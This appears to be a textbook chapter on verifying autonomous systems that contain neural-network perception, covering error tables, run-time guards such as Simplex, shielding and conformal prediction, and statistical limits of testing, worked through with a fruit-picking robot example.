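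## Including a learned component in the guarantee

The robot can count its own failed picks, because each one leaves the gripper empty. Before it moves its arm, it must also check whether a person is within reach, which it does with a camera and a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose constants, often millions of them, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer.

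A learned component is hard to specify formally. For a sorting program, an engineer can write down what counts as a correct output and prove that the program always produces one. Proving that the detector reports a person whenever there is one in the image would require a formula over pixel values that separates pictures of people from, for example, pictures of ladders with coats hanging on them. Nobody has such a formula. The best available definition is a collection of images that people have labelled by hand, so evidence about how often the detector is right has to come from samples.

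### Replacing the network with an error table

The main workaround treats the network as a black box. Engineers run it on labelled test images and count how often each true situation leads to each output. Dividing each count by the total for that situation estimates the probability of each output. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in the Markov chain, and a model checker can then analyse the whole system as usual.

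Suppose a person is within the robot's reach on 2% of picks, and the detector misses 3% of the people in front of it. The robot then reaches towards an undetected person with probability 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 per pick. Over 200 independent picks, the chance that this happens at least once is about 11%. Even if the picks are not independent, the chance is at most 200 × 0.0006, or 12%.

The same table also affects the grower's original requirement. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of the picks with nobody near, and the robot abandons the fruit at every alarm. Alarms then interrupt 6.8% of picks, and the probability of getting the fruit at *r* = 0.8 falls from 0.911 to 0.842. Even constant retrying reaches only 0.867. The robot could wait and look again instead, but that gives the detector another chance to miss the same person. If the person stays for three looks and the errors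 are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 8.7%.

The 3% miss rate is an estimate from 30 misses in 1,000 test images of people. At 95% confidence, the one-sided Okamoto bound puts the true rate at no more than 0.069, which raises the hazard bound to about 0.0014 per pick, or 24% over 200 independent picks. The tighter Clopper-Pearson method gives a miss rate of at most 0.040 and a hazard of at most 0.0008 per pick. Both hazard bounds treat the 2% as known.

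### DeepDECS and TaxiNet

This method is developed in detail in two studies from 2023 and 2024. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present DeepDECS in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. DeepDECS designs a controller to account for a network's known errors. Their main example is a mobile robot that stops at waypoints. At each one, a network predicts whether another moving agent is on a collision course with the robot, and the controller then decides whether the robot waits or moves on. The probability of a collision-free journey must be at least 0.9.

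DeepDECS works in three stages:

1. It runs the network on test data and builds a separate error table for each result of one or more run-time checks. One such check asks whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8.
2. It takes a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception and inserts the error tables.
3. It searches for controllers that meet the requirements and offer the best trade-offs between safety and speed.

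In the first stage, 28,843 of 49,000 test inputs passed the confidence check. The network was right on 95% of those but on only 56% of the rest. Passing the check cuts false alarms from 50% to 5%, but it cuts missed collision courses only from 11% to 7%.

In this example, another agent is nearby 80% of the time, and a nearby agent is on a collision course 25% of the time, so a robot that never waits collides on 20% of its moves. Based on the counts in the error tables, waiting whenever the network predicts a collision reduces this to about 2.8%, with an average wait of 2.3 time units. Moving only after a "clear" prediction that also passes the check reduces it to about 1.2%, but increases the average wait to 4.0 units. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that a controller with perfect perception can match any controller that relies on the network. If no controller meets a requirement with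 perfect perception, engineers therefore don't need to search for one that meets it using the network.

TaxiNet is a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, sorted these estimates into five position bands and three heading bands, and measured the errors on 11,108 images. For the heading, the table is:

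| True heading | Output: straight | Output: left | Output: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

PRISM used these probabilities, a simple controller and a model of the aircraft's movement to compute the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The computation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

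That calculation assumes the measured shares are exact. When Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to compute confidence intervals for the result, the tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours. An interval Markov chain built from the same counts should scale much better, though its bounds would be looser. They also left every transition that never occurred in the data out of the confidence interval calculation. The 0% in the table is based on 2,101 images, so the true error rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

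The data are also scarcest where safety depends on them most. There are 4,084 images with the aircraft near the centre line, and TaxiNet places 84% of them in the correct band. The far-left band, the last before the edge of the taxiway, has only 398 images, and TaxiNet classifies 25% of them correctly.

### Separate tables for separate conditions

Both studies assume that the test images are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet in operation. Suppose the fruit-picking robot's detector misses 1% of standing people and 21% of crouching people. A test set in which one person in ten is crouching gives the 3% miss rate used above. If half the people near the robot at harvest are crouching under low branches, the true miss rate is 11%. The hazard is then 0.0022 per pick, well above the bound of 0.0014 that was supposed to hold with 95% confidence.

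One remedy is to measure a separate table for each condition. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

These figures do not measure how dangerous the dark is, because the same mistake can be harmless or harmful depending on where the aircraft is. In the dark, TaxiNet often outputs "centred, pointing left". It did so in 765 images where the aircraft was left of centre and pointing straight. Under Păsăreanu and colleagues' control rules, the correct response is to turn right, which is also the command that the mistaken output produces. But TaxiNet gave the same output in 621 images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, and turning right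 from that position takes it off the centre line. Comparing the effects of such mistakes requires a model that includes the controller and the aircraft.

Watson and colleagues build one Markov chain for each condition and then join them. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each starting state, they compute the probability of an error during the scenario and the probability of ending it safely in each state. These probabilities can then be combined over a sequence of scenarios without a new analysis. In their illustration, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, stays there with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. Over two scenarios, the failure probability from state 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

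For TaxiNet, they computed the worst case over all starts in which the aircraft is centred and straight with probability at least 0.9:

| Two scenarios of 20 steps | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table from all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled table makes the system look far worse than it is in daylight and far better than it is in the dark. An operator who saw only the pooled figure of 0.307 would probably reject the system altogether, while one who saw the separate figures might keep it for well-lit taxiways.

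Watson and colleagues offer a rule for scenarios whose order is not known in advance. Engineers look for a condition on the aircraft's starting position that still holds at the end of every scenario. If the error probability of each scenario is at most ε whenever that condition holds, then the probability of error after *k* scenarios in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be as low as 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.096 after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, their search found ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.974 after ten, correct but too high to be of much use to the operator.

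They also applied the method to a simulated model race car that locates itself by laser. The worst-case error probability was 0.338 for four left turns and 0.069 for four right turns. For straight segments, they proved a bound of zero over any distance. The method treats any output that never appeared in the test data as impossible, so even a bound of zero applies only to the table built from that data and does not guarantee that the car will make no errors.

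Watson and colleagues advise treating their error probabilities with caution because the models are so coarse. They also leave to future work gradual changes such as dusk, when an aircraft is in neither the bright scenario nor the dark one.

### Errors that occur together

To make the fruit-picking robot safer, its designers could have it take three images before each pick and stop if the detector finds a person in any of them. The robot would then reach towards a person only if the detector missed them in all three images. If the errors are independent, the hazard per pick is 0.02 × 0.03³, or about 0.0000005. If they are fully correlated, so that a person missed once is missed every time, it is still 0.0006. Assuming independence rather than full correlation therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of about 1,100, and a test set of unrelated single images provides no evidence about which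 assumption is closer to the truth.

Misses in repeated images of the same person are usually partly correlated. Suppose 2% of the people within reach are half hidden by leaves and the detector always misses them, while it misses about 1% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is still 3%, but taking three images reduces the hazard only to 0.0004, because nearly all the remaining hazard comes from the half-hidden people, whom the detector misses in every image.

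To measure this, engineers have to test whole encounters. If they record three consecutive images in each of 1,000 encounters and the detector never misses all three, the rate of triple misses is at most 0.003 at 95% confidence. This gives a hazard of at most 0.00006, which is a tenth of the original figure but more than 100 times the figure that assumes independence. To confirm that lower figure, they would need about 111,000 encounters without a triple miss.

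The TaxiNet models make a similar assumption, drawing from the table for each new image regardless of the last error. On a real taxiway, a patch of shadow can easily cause errors on several images in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues also model position and heading errors as independent of each other, which they call a simplification. Watson and colleagues use a joint table for the two, but still draw from it independently at every step.

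Engineers can avoid the question by giving up probabilities. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) replace the perception system with a model that lists a set of possible outputs for each situation. They look for a controller that is safe for every output in the set, test it in a detailed simulator, and use any unsafe run to correct the set. Because a model that allows one miss also allows three in a row, they don't need to assume anything about how misses are correlated. However, the sets come from failures the simulator happened to produce, and Ghosh and colleagues do not claim that they contain every possible error. The search ends when a fixed number of attempts finds no further unsafe run. The approach would also be very restrictive for the fruit-picking robot, because if the detector might miss anyone, the only safe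 controller is one that never moves the arm.

### Combining proofs and tests: ScenicProver

Another way to limit the dependence on test data is to prove whatever can be proved without it. ScenicProver, a tool by Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), divides a system into components and gives each one a contract, which specifies what the component guarantees under certain assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a formal proof, a batch of simulations or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then calculates the guarantee that the combined evidence supports for the whole system.

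If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, however their failures are correlated. When both probabilities are high, this bound is only slightly lower than the one independence would give. For two contracts at 0.99, the bound is 0.98 rather than 0.9801.

The first case study is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is reliable when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is reliable when there is no rain or snow. If both are accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this, and their proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so they could spend all their simulation time on the remaining 65%.

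After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind, and proofs cover 53% of the situations. The bound after eight hours rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, at 99.9% confidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and the proof assistant Lean checked them.

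These results demonstrate the accounting well, but they provide little evidence about perception because neither case study contains a neural network. The "camera" in the braking system takes the true distance and adds a little random noise, so it has none of the strange, systematic errors that make networks hard to trust. Vin and colleagues state that the bounds hold only for the simulated system. The bounds also depend on the sensor specifications and on an assumed 99% bound for the brakes. Even with a guarantee of 94.59%, the system could still fail in about one case out of 18.

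### What neural network verifiers prove

Some tools, called neural network verifiers, do look inside the network. A verifier takes a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. A typical use is to check whether the network gives the same label to every image that differs from a particular test image by at most a small amount per pixel. There are far too many such images to test one by one, so a proof is a much stronger result than testing a sample.

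A small network shows how many of these tools work. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. The verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper bounds shows only that the output is at most 2, which is not enough. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one of the units is always 0, so the output is at most 1, which proves the property. A large network can require too many splits to check.

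*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual comparison of tools for verifying neural networks. The competition had 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones, and seven tools completed it. α,β-CROWN, which combines calculating bounds with splitting, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and then PyRAT.

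The scoring rules show how difficult it is to check such tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally do not know the correct answers. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that violates the property. A false claim of proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The network a tool analyses can also differ from the network that runs in the product. Some tools reported outputs for their counterexamples that differed from those the organisers got by running the network in standard software. Rounding can cause such differences, as it does in probabilistic model checkers. The organisers used the standard software's outputs to check counterexamples. A proof that covers infinitely many inputs can't be checked so simply, so a careful user would want to know whether the verifier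 allows for rounding. PyRAT's developers say that theirs does. It also matters which method produced a result, because NNV, which placed fifth, has an option for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Even a valid proof of this kind doesn't show that the network perceives correctly. If the detector misses a crouching person in a test image, a verifier may well prove that it also misses that person in every slightly altered version. If the detector gets the image right, the proof covers small changes to those pixels, but it doesn't cover the same person standing one step to the left, because that move completely changes thousands of pixels. Engineers can measure the share of test images on which the detector is both correct and provably stable, but that share is again an estimate from samples and depends on representative data as much as the error table does. Calinescu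 and colleagues use stability more modestly, as one of the run-time checks that help decide when to trust an output.

### Components that keep learning

All these measurements describe one version of a network. If the robot retrains its detector every night on the day's images, the 30 misses in 1,000 were measured on a detector it no longer uses. The new version may be better on average and still miss people whom the old one found. Vin and colleagues note that even small changes from fine-tuning can invalidate all the earlier analysis. Their contracts reduce how much must be redone, because only the changed component needs new evidence. In the braking system, the proof about the median would still hold with a new camera network.

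Calinescu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the network does not learn during operation. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to changing networks. After an update, the system uses a table of the new network's measured errors to design a new controller, with PRISM computing the properties. The adaptation loop must therefore keep the error table current along with its other quantities. The new controller can only be as good as this table, and producing the table requires labelled images.

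Testing every version on the same images is risky. Suppose engineers train ten versions that all have a true miss rate of 3%, test them on the same 1,000 images and deploy the one with the fewest misses. If the versions make their errors on different images, the deployed version will have about 22 misses on average, although it is no better than the others. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the permitted probability of a wrong bound among the versions. Covering 100 versions at once with 95% confidence raises the Okamoto bound for a version with 30 misses from 0.069 to 0.092. The correction works only if the test images and the earlier test results do not influence the training.

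Fresh images avoid the problem, but the robot cannot label them itself. It can detect a failed pick from the empty gripper, but a missed person usually walks away and leaves nothing in the log. Someone would have to search the recordings for people the detector missed. Finding 30 misses at the original rates would require reviewing about 50,000 picks.

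## Guarding a learned component at run time

Measuring how often the detector misses people takes a lot of work, and retraining the network invalidates the result. Engineers can instead add a guard, a simpler mechanism that checks the network's output while the robot works and overrides it when necessary.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic guard is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its inventors meant it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for replacing controllers while a system runs. It has three parts:

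- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network;
- a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified;
- a decision module, which switches to the fallback when the first controller's actions could lead to danger and, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, switches back once the system is safe and stable.

To prove this works, engineers find a set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The decision module lets the network act only if the next state will be in that set. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, whatever the network does.

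For the robot, the fallback could be to brake the arm when a proximity sensor detects someone. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It stops after 0.3 seconds, having travelled 0.2 metres. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.48 metres, so the sensor has to detect people at least 0.68 metres away. If its range is only 0.5 metres, the proof holds only for arm speeds up to 0.69 metres per second. If its readings can also be wrong by 0.1 metres, the limit drops to 0.51 metres per second.

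The proof holds only if the estimate of where the person is is correct, the model of the brakes and of how people move is valid, and there is enough time to recover. The model does not cover someone who runs at the arm.

A fallback that works from more states lets the network act more freely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore switches between several verified fallbacks for a mobile robot. The paper reports that the robot stayed safe under injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation drove it.

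*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of Simplex for perception in self-driving cars. A laser-based detector, simple enough to analyse geometrically, checks for obstacles that the neural network missed. It provably detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The proof assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away.

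### When the guard misses the same people

The camera and network alone leave a hazard of 0.0006 per pick. Adding the proximity sensor multiplies this by the sensor's miss rate among people the camera missed. If the sensor misses 1 in 1,000 of these people, the hazard falls to 0.0000006. If dust impairs both devices and the sensor misses 20% of these people, the hazard is 0.00012. Over 200 independent picks, the chance of reaching towards an undetected person is 0.012% in the first case and 2.4% in the second.

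The grower can't tell which case applies from the sensor's data sheet, because it gives the miss rate only for people in general. A sensor that misses 1 person in 1,000 overall might miss only people the camera also misses. It would then miss 3.3% of the people the camera misses, and the hazard would be 0.00002. The hazard can't be higher than that with such a sensor, but only if the manufacturer tested it in conditions as dusty as the orchard.

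Engineers therefore have to measure the sensor on people the camera missed. A test with 1,000 people yields about 30 such people. If the sensor detects all 30, then at 95% confidence its conditional miss rate is at most 9.5% and the hazard is at most 0.000057. To confirm a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the sensor would have to detect all of 2,995 people the camera missed, which would take about 100,000 encounters. Staging encounters in dust or behind leaves would produce camera misses much faster, but the result would then depend on staging the right conditions.

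Some of the dependence is visible in the design. Bansal and colleagues model the software as a graph along which faults spread. They prove that a guard loses its guarantee if it uses the output of anything upstream of the component it guards. For example, if a program crops the camera images before the detector receives them, a guard that uses the cropped images can't detect a person the cropping removed.

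They do allow the guard to use outputs from a separate branch, such as lane detection, so that the car doesn't brake for an obstacle in another lane. In their test car, however, one network detects both lanes and obstacles using the same sensors, so "independent" means only that neither output feeds into the other. Fog could degrade both outputs at once, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

A second camera running the same network would be a particularly poor guard. *GURU* (2026) notes that in nuclear instrumentation, the main worry about simultaneous failures is that identical copies share the same software faults, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

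### Uncertain readings and repeated proposals

The Simplex proof treats the sensor's reading as the truth. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, replace the reading with a range of possible states. Their guard computes the actions that are safe in every state within the range and allows only those. If the network has no other way to control the motors, the probability of a safety violation during the run is at most

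**Γ + η**

where Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range, and η is the probability that the safety argument for the fallback and the allowed actions fails. Nothing in this bound depends on the network, so engineers can retrain it every night without redoing the argument. But Γ has to cover the whole run. A range that is right with probability 99.9% at each step guarantees only Γ ≤ 0.2 over 200 steps.

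Many guards instead test each proposed action separately, and Wan and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and the network keeps proposing actions until one passes. If ten proposals are all unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50, it is 92%.

They also prove a limit on every guard. Suppose a proximity sensor gives the same readings for a branch as for a person's arm. A guard that lets the robot continue 90% of the time when the object is a branch must also let it continue 90% of the time when the object is an arm. A better algorithm cannot avoid this. The designers need a better sensor, a fallback that is safe in both cases, or a robot that stops for branches too.

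### Shielding

A shield leaves the learned controller in charge but overrides individual actions. For each available action, it uses a model, usually an MDP, to compute the probability of disaster if the controller acts as safely as possible from then on. If the probability for the chosen action exceeds a limit, the shield substitutes a safer one.

A shield with a risk limit of zero is provably safe and never interferes with a controller that is already safe, but in an orchard full of people it might block nearly every pick. Allowing a little risk at each step doesn't solve this, because the risks add up. A shield that allows any pick with a risk of up to 0.001 can allow a total risk of 18% over 200 picks. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the risk over a fixed number of future steps, but does not count risk already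 taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without also restricting some controllers that already meet it. In the paper's example, a coin toss leads to one of two states. Each state offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. A controller exceeds the limit only if it chooses the disastrous action in both states. The shield observes only the state that the coin selected, so it can't tell what the controller would have done in the other.

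Their solution is to commit in advance to which risks the shield will allow, and to add a new one only if the worst controller that could still get through stays within the limit. They tested it on four benchmarks with up to 87,000 states. One is a power-management problem in which the controller serves requests before a battery runs out. With a controller that ignores safety and a limit of 0.05, the results were:

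| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Common shield that limits the added risk of each action | 0.479 | 100% |
| Zero-risk shield | 0.000 | 77% |
| New shield, built during operation | 0.047 | 84% |
| New shield, built from logs | 0.050 | 85% |

The first shield had no effect, since the controller's result was 0.479 with or without it. That shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of benchmark, controller and limit. The two new shields stayed within the limit every time, and the slower one handled at least 700 decisions a second.

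These guarantees hold for an MDP that Heck and colleagues assume is fully known. If engineers have to learn the model from data, they can compute the shield from intervals for the transition probabilities and assume the worst case within them, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs* does with PRISM.

Other shields work without a complete model. *ProSh* (2025) relies on a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee is only as good as that estimate. Its theory also covers only environments without randomness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. They report considerably safer training in a simulated city, with no loss of task performance. A learned guard like this is useful, but because it is also a learned component, it needs its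 own evidence.

### Conformal prediction

For a guard that has to predict where a person will be, no exact model exists. Conformal prediction takes any predictor and calculates from its past errors how large a safety margin to add. Suppose the guard predicts the distance between the person and the arm at the next step. Overestimating this distance is dangerous, so the procedure is:

1. Collect 99 separate encounters that nobody used to train the predictor. These are the calibration data.
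2. Give each encounter a score, the predicted distance minus the actual distance.
3. Sort the scores. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is number 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95 in the list, the 95th smallest.
4. During operation, subtract the threshold from every prediction. If the threshold is 0.12 metres and the predicted distance is 0.75, the guard uses 0.63. This is less than the 0.68 metres the arm needs, so it brakes.

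The method works because the new encounter's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95. A poor predictor makes the margin larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

This argument requires the encounters to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 encounters is equally probable. Independent encounters under the same conditions are exchangeable. Ninety-nine images of one person followed by an image of somebody else are not exchangeable, and neither are 99 encounters in June followed by one in October.

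A guard that looks 20 steps ahead needs all 20 margins to hold at once. Under the union bound, each step gets a twentieth of the permitted error, or 0.25%. With *n* scores sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold is the score at rank 0.9975 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, which exists only if *n* is at least 399. With fewer calibration runs, the only valid margin is infinite. Engineers can avoid this by scoring each run by its largest error over the 20 steps. Each run then has only one score, and 99 runs are again enough.

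### An average over situations

The 95% is an average over encounters and over possible sets of calibration data. If 90% of people are standing and 10% are crouching, the margin can hold for 99% of those standing and only 59% of those crouching, and still hold for 95% overall. Also, about one in 40 calibration sets of 99 independent encounters gives a threshold whose true coverage is below 90%.

The average is also a poor measure of how well a guard predicts collisions, because collisions are rare. If 5% of predictions concern an actual collision, a guard can get all of those wrong and still be right 95% of the time.

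### Guarantees when conditions change

Two variants relax the assumption that conditions stay the same.

**Robust conformal prediction** assumes a limit on how far the distribution can shift. If engineers know that no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points between calibration and operation, they can calibrate for a 2% error rate, using the 98th smallest of 99 scores, and have at most 5% errors in operation. If the shift could reach 5 points, no finite margin would guarantee that 5% limit. The engineers also have to justify the assumed limit on the shift, which is hard for conditions they haven't seen.

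**Adaptive conformal prediction** assumes nothing about the shift. After each prediction, it updates the error rate δₜ that it uses to choose the threshold:

**δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)**

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise. An error therefore widens the next margin, and a correct prediction narrows it slightly.

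This guarantees only the long-run average. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the share of errors over *T* steps is at most 0.1 + 21/*T*, which over 200 steps is 20.5% rather than 10%. In the worst case, the first 23 predictions are all wrong before the margin becomes infinite, and a person can walk into the arm in far less time than those predictions take.

The update also requires later feedback on whether the guard was right. This feedback is available for the position of a person the guard is tracking, but not for a person it never detected.

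### Conformal monitors on simulated cars

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive conformal prediction with these values of δ and γ in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. Their monitor predicts a car's path five steps ahead and raises an alarm if the car might come too close to an obstacle. They used two simulated cars controlled by neural networks. The first, a small car in a corridor, lost five of its 21 laser rays. The second, a race car, had trained with one other vehicle on the track and then faced up to five.

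In some tests they also retrained the path predictor on data from the new conditions. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct:

| Method | Small car: recall | Small car: precision | Race car: recall | Race car: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
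| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

For the small car, the adaptive margin caught no more violations than the ordinary one, and nearly all the improvement came from retraining. Retraining requires data from the new conditions, so the high recall doesn't apply when a car first encounters them. The robust variant's guarantee did not apply, because the estimated shift was larger than the method permits.

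Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, so their tests don't cover obstacles that a perception system misses. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies conformal prediction to early warnings for test pilots, but describes its work as a proof of concept.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of guard raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Conformal prediction can set its threshold. If engineers score 99 familiar images for strangeness and flag any new image that scores above the 95th smallest, the guard raises false alarms on at most 5% of familiar images. This bound doesn't cover how many unfamiliar images the guard catches.

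Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily dangerous. Lin and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the motion looked very different from the training data, yet the pole stayed safely upright. A guard that checks only for unfamiliar inputs can also miss dangerous ones. If the training images include the half-hidden people whom the detector always misses, the guard has nothing unusual to flag.

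### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

Suppose leaves trigger the proximity sensor on 2% of the picks that the camera has correctly cleared, and the robot abandons the fruit each time. At *r* = 0.8, the probability of getting the fruit is 0.842 with the camera's false alarms alone, and 0.822 once the sensor's are included. Only about one in 32 of the sensor's stops is for a person, so the grower may well be tempted to switch the sensor off.

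False alarms also make the robot use its fallback more often, and the fallback can be dangerous. An arm that halts suddenly could pin someone's hand against a branch. The sensor stops the arm on about 1.9% of picks. If one stop in 10,000 injures somebody, the stops add a hazard of 0.0000019 per pick, about three times the 0.0000006 that remains when the sensor works well. The guard is still worth having, since the hazard without it was 0.0006, but most of the remaining hazard comes from the fallback.

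When every action exceeds the risk limit, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs* allows those closest in risk to the safest one. This is sensible, but the limit no longer holds. Bansal and colleagues start from a perception guard that can only bring the car to a full stop, which is a poor choice on a motorway. Their own design first reports the violated constraint to the driving software, which can then propose another action. The guard intervenes only if that action also fails the check.

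The fruit-picking robot might prevent some injuries by braking more gently, but it would take longer to stop. If the arm brakes half as hard, the highest speed at which the sensor's 0.5-metre range is enough falls from 0.69 to 0.41 metres per second.

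## Testing the guarantee against field operation

Trials in a real orchard include the hidden fruit whether or not the model does. But they are slow, and the rarer the failure, the more trials the grower needs.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the grower wants to claim that the robot hits a branch on at most one pick in 1,000, and it has never hit one so far. After *n* independent picks without a collision, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit at 95% confidence is the collision probability *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05:

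**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded up. For a limit of 0.001, the grower needs 2,995 picks without a collision, or about 4,740 if the test allows one collision. The grower has to choose between the two tests before seeing any results.

The zero-failure test also rejects many good robots. A robot that hits a branch on one pick in 10,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, but it has a 26% chance of at least one collision in 2,995 picks.

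### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety-critical systems have to meet far stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, recall that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour prompted their original work. The zero-failure bound requires about 3 billion hours of testing for this rate, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 342 years, and nobody could change the software during the test.

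Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no statistical method avoids this problem. They consider two. Reliability growth models predict the future failure rate from how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers fix faults. But if the longest gap so far is 1,000 hours, a prediction of a billion hours is an extrapolation that nobody can check. The second method is to have separate teams write two versions of the program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming independence requires measuring how often they fail together, which takes as long as the original test.

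Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no information about the failure rate, *t* hours without a failure give only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. They also examine arguments from a system's structure and from good engineering practice. They find that combining all this evidence with testing supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not a claim that the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹.

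One reply is to accept the argument and require less reliability of the software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. A designer can make a modest level sufficient, for example by giving the arm a motor too weak to injure anyone. The standards don't really resolve the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A more ambitious reply is to ask whether the software contains any faults at all, instead of how often it fails.

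### What adaptation does to the evidence

The zero-failure bound assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, which is rarely true of a system that reconfigures itself. Suppose the adaptation manager can move the arm slowly or fast. In 3,000 picks without a collision, it chose slow 2,700 times and fast 300 times. The limit of 0.001 applies to that mix of speeds. For fast picks alone, the grower has only 300 trials, so the limit is 0.01.

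Testing every configuration separately soon becomes impractical. With 216 configurations, as in DeltaIoT, 95% confidence in each limit separately would take 2,995 failure-free trials per configuration, or about 647,000 in all. For 95% confidence in all 216 limits at once, the total would be about 1.8 million.

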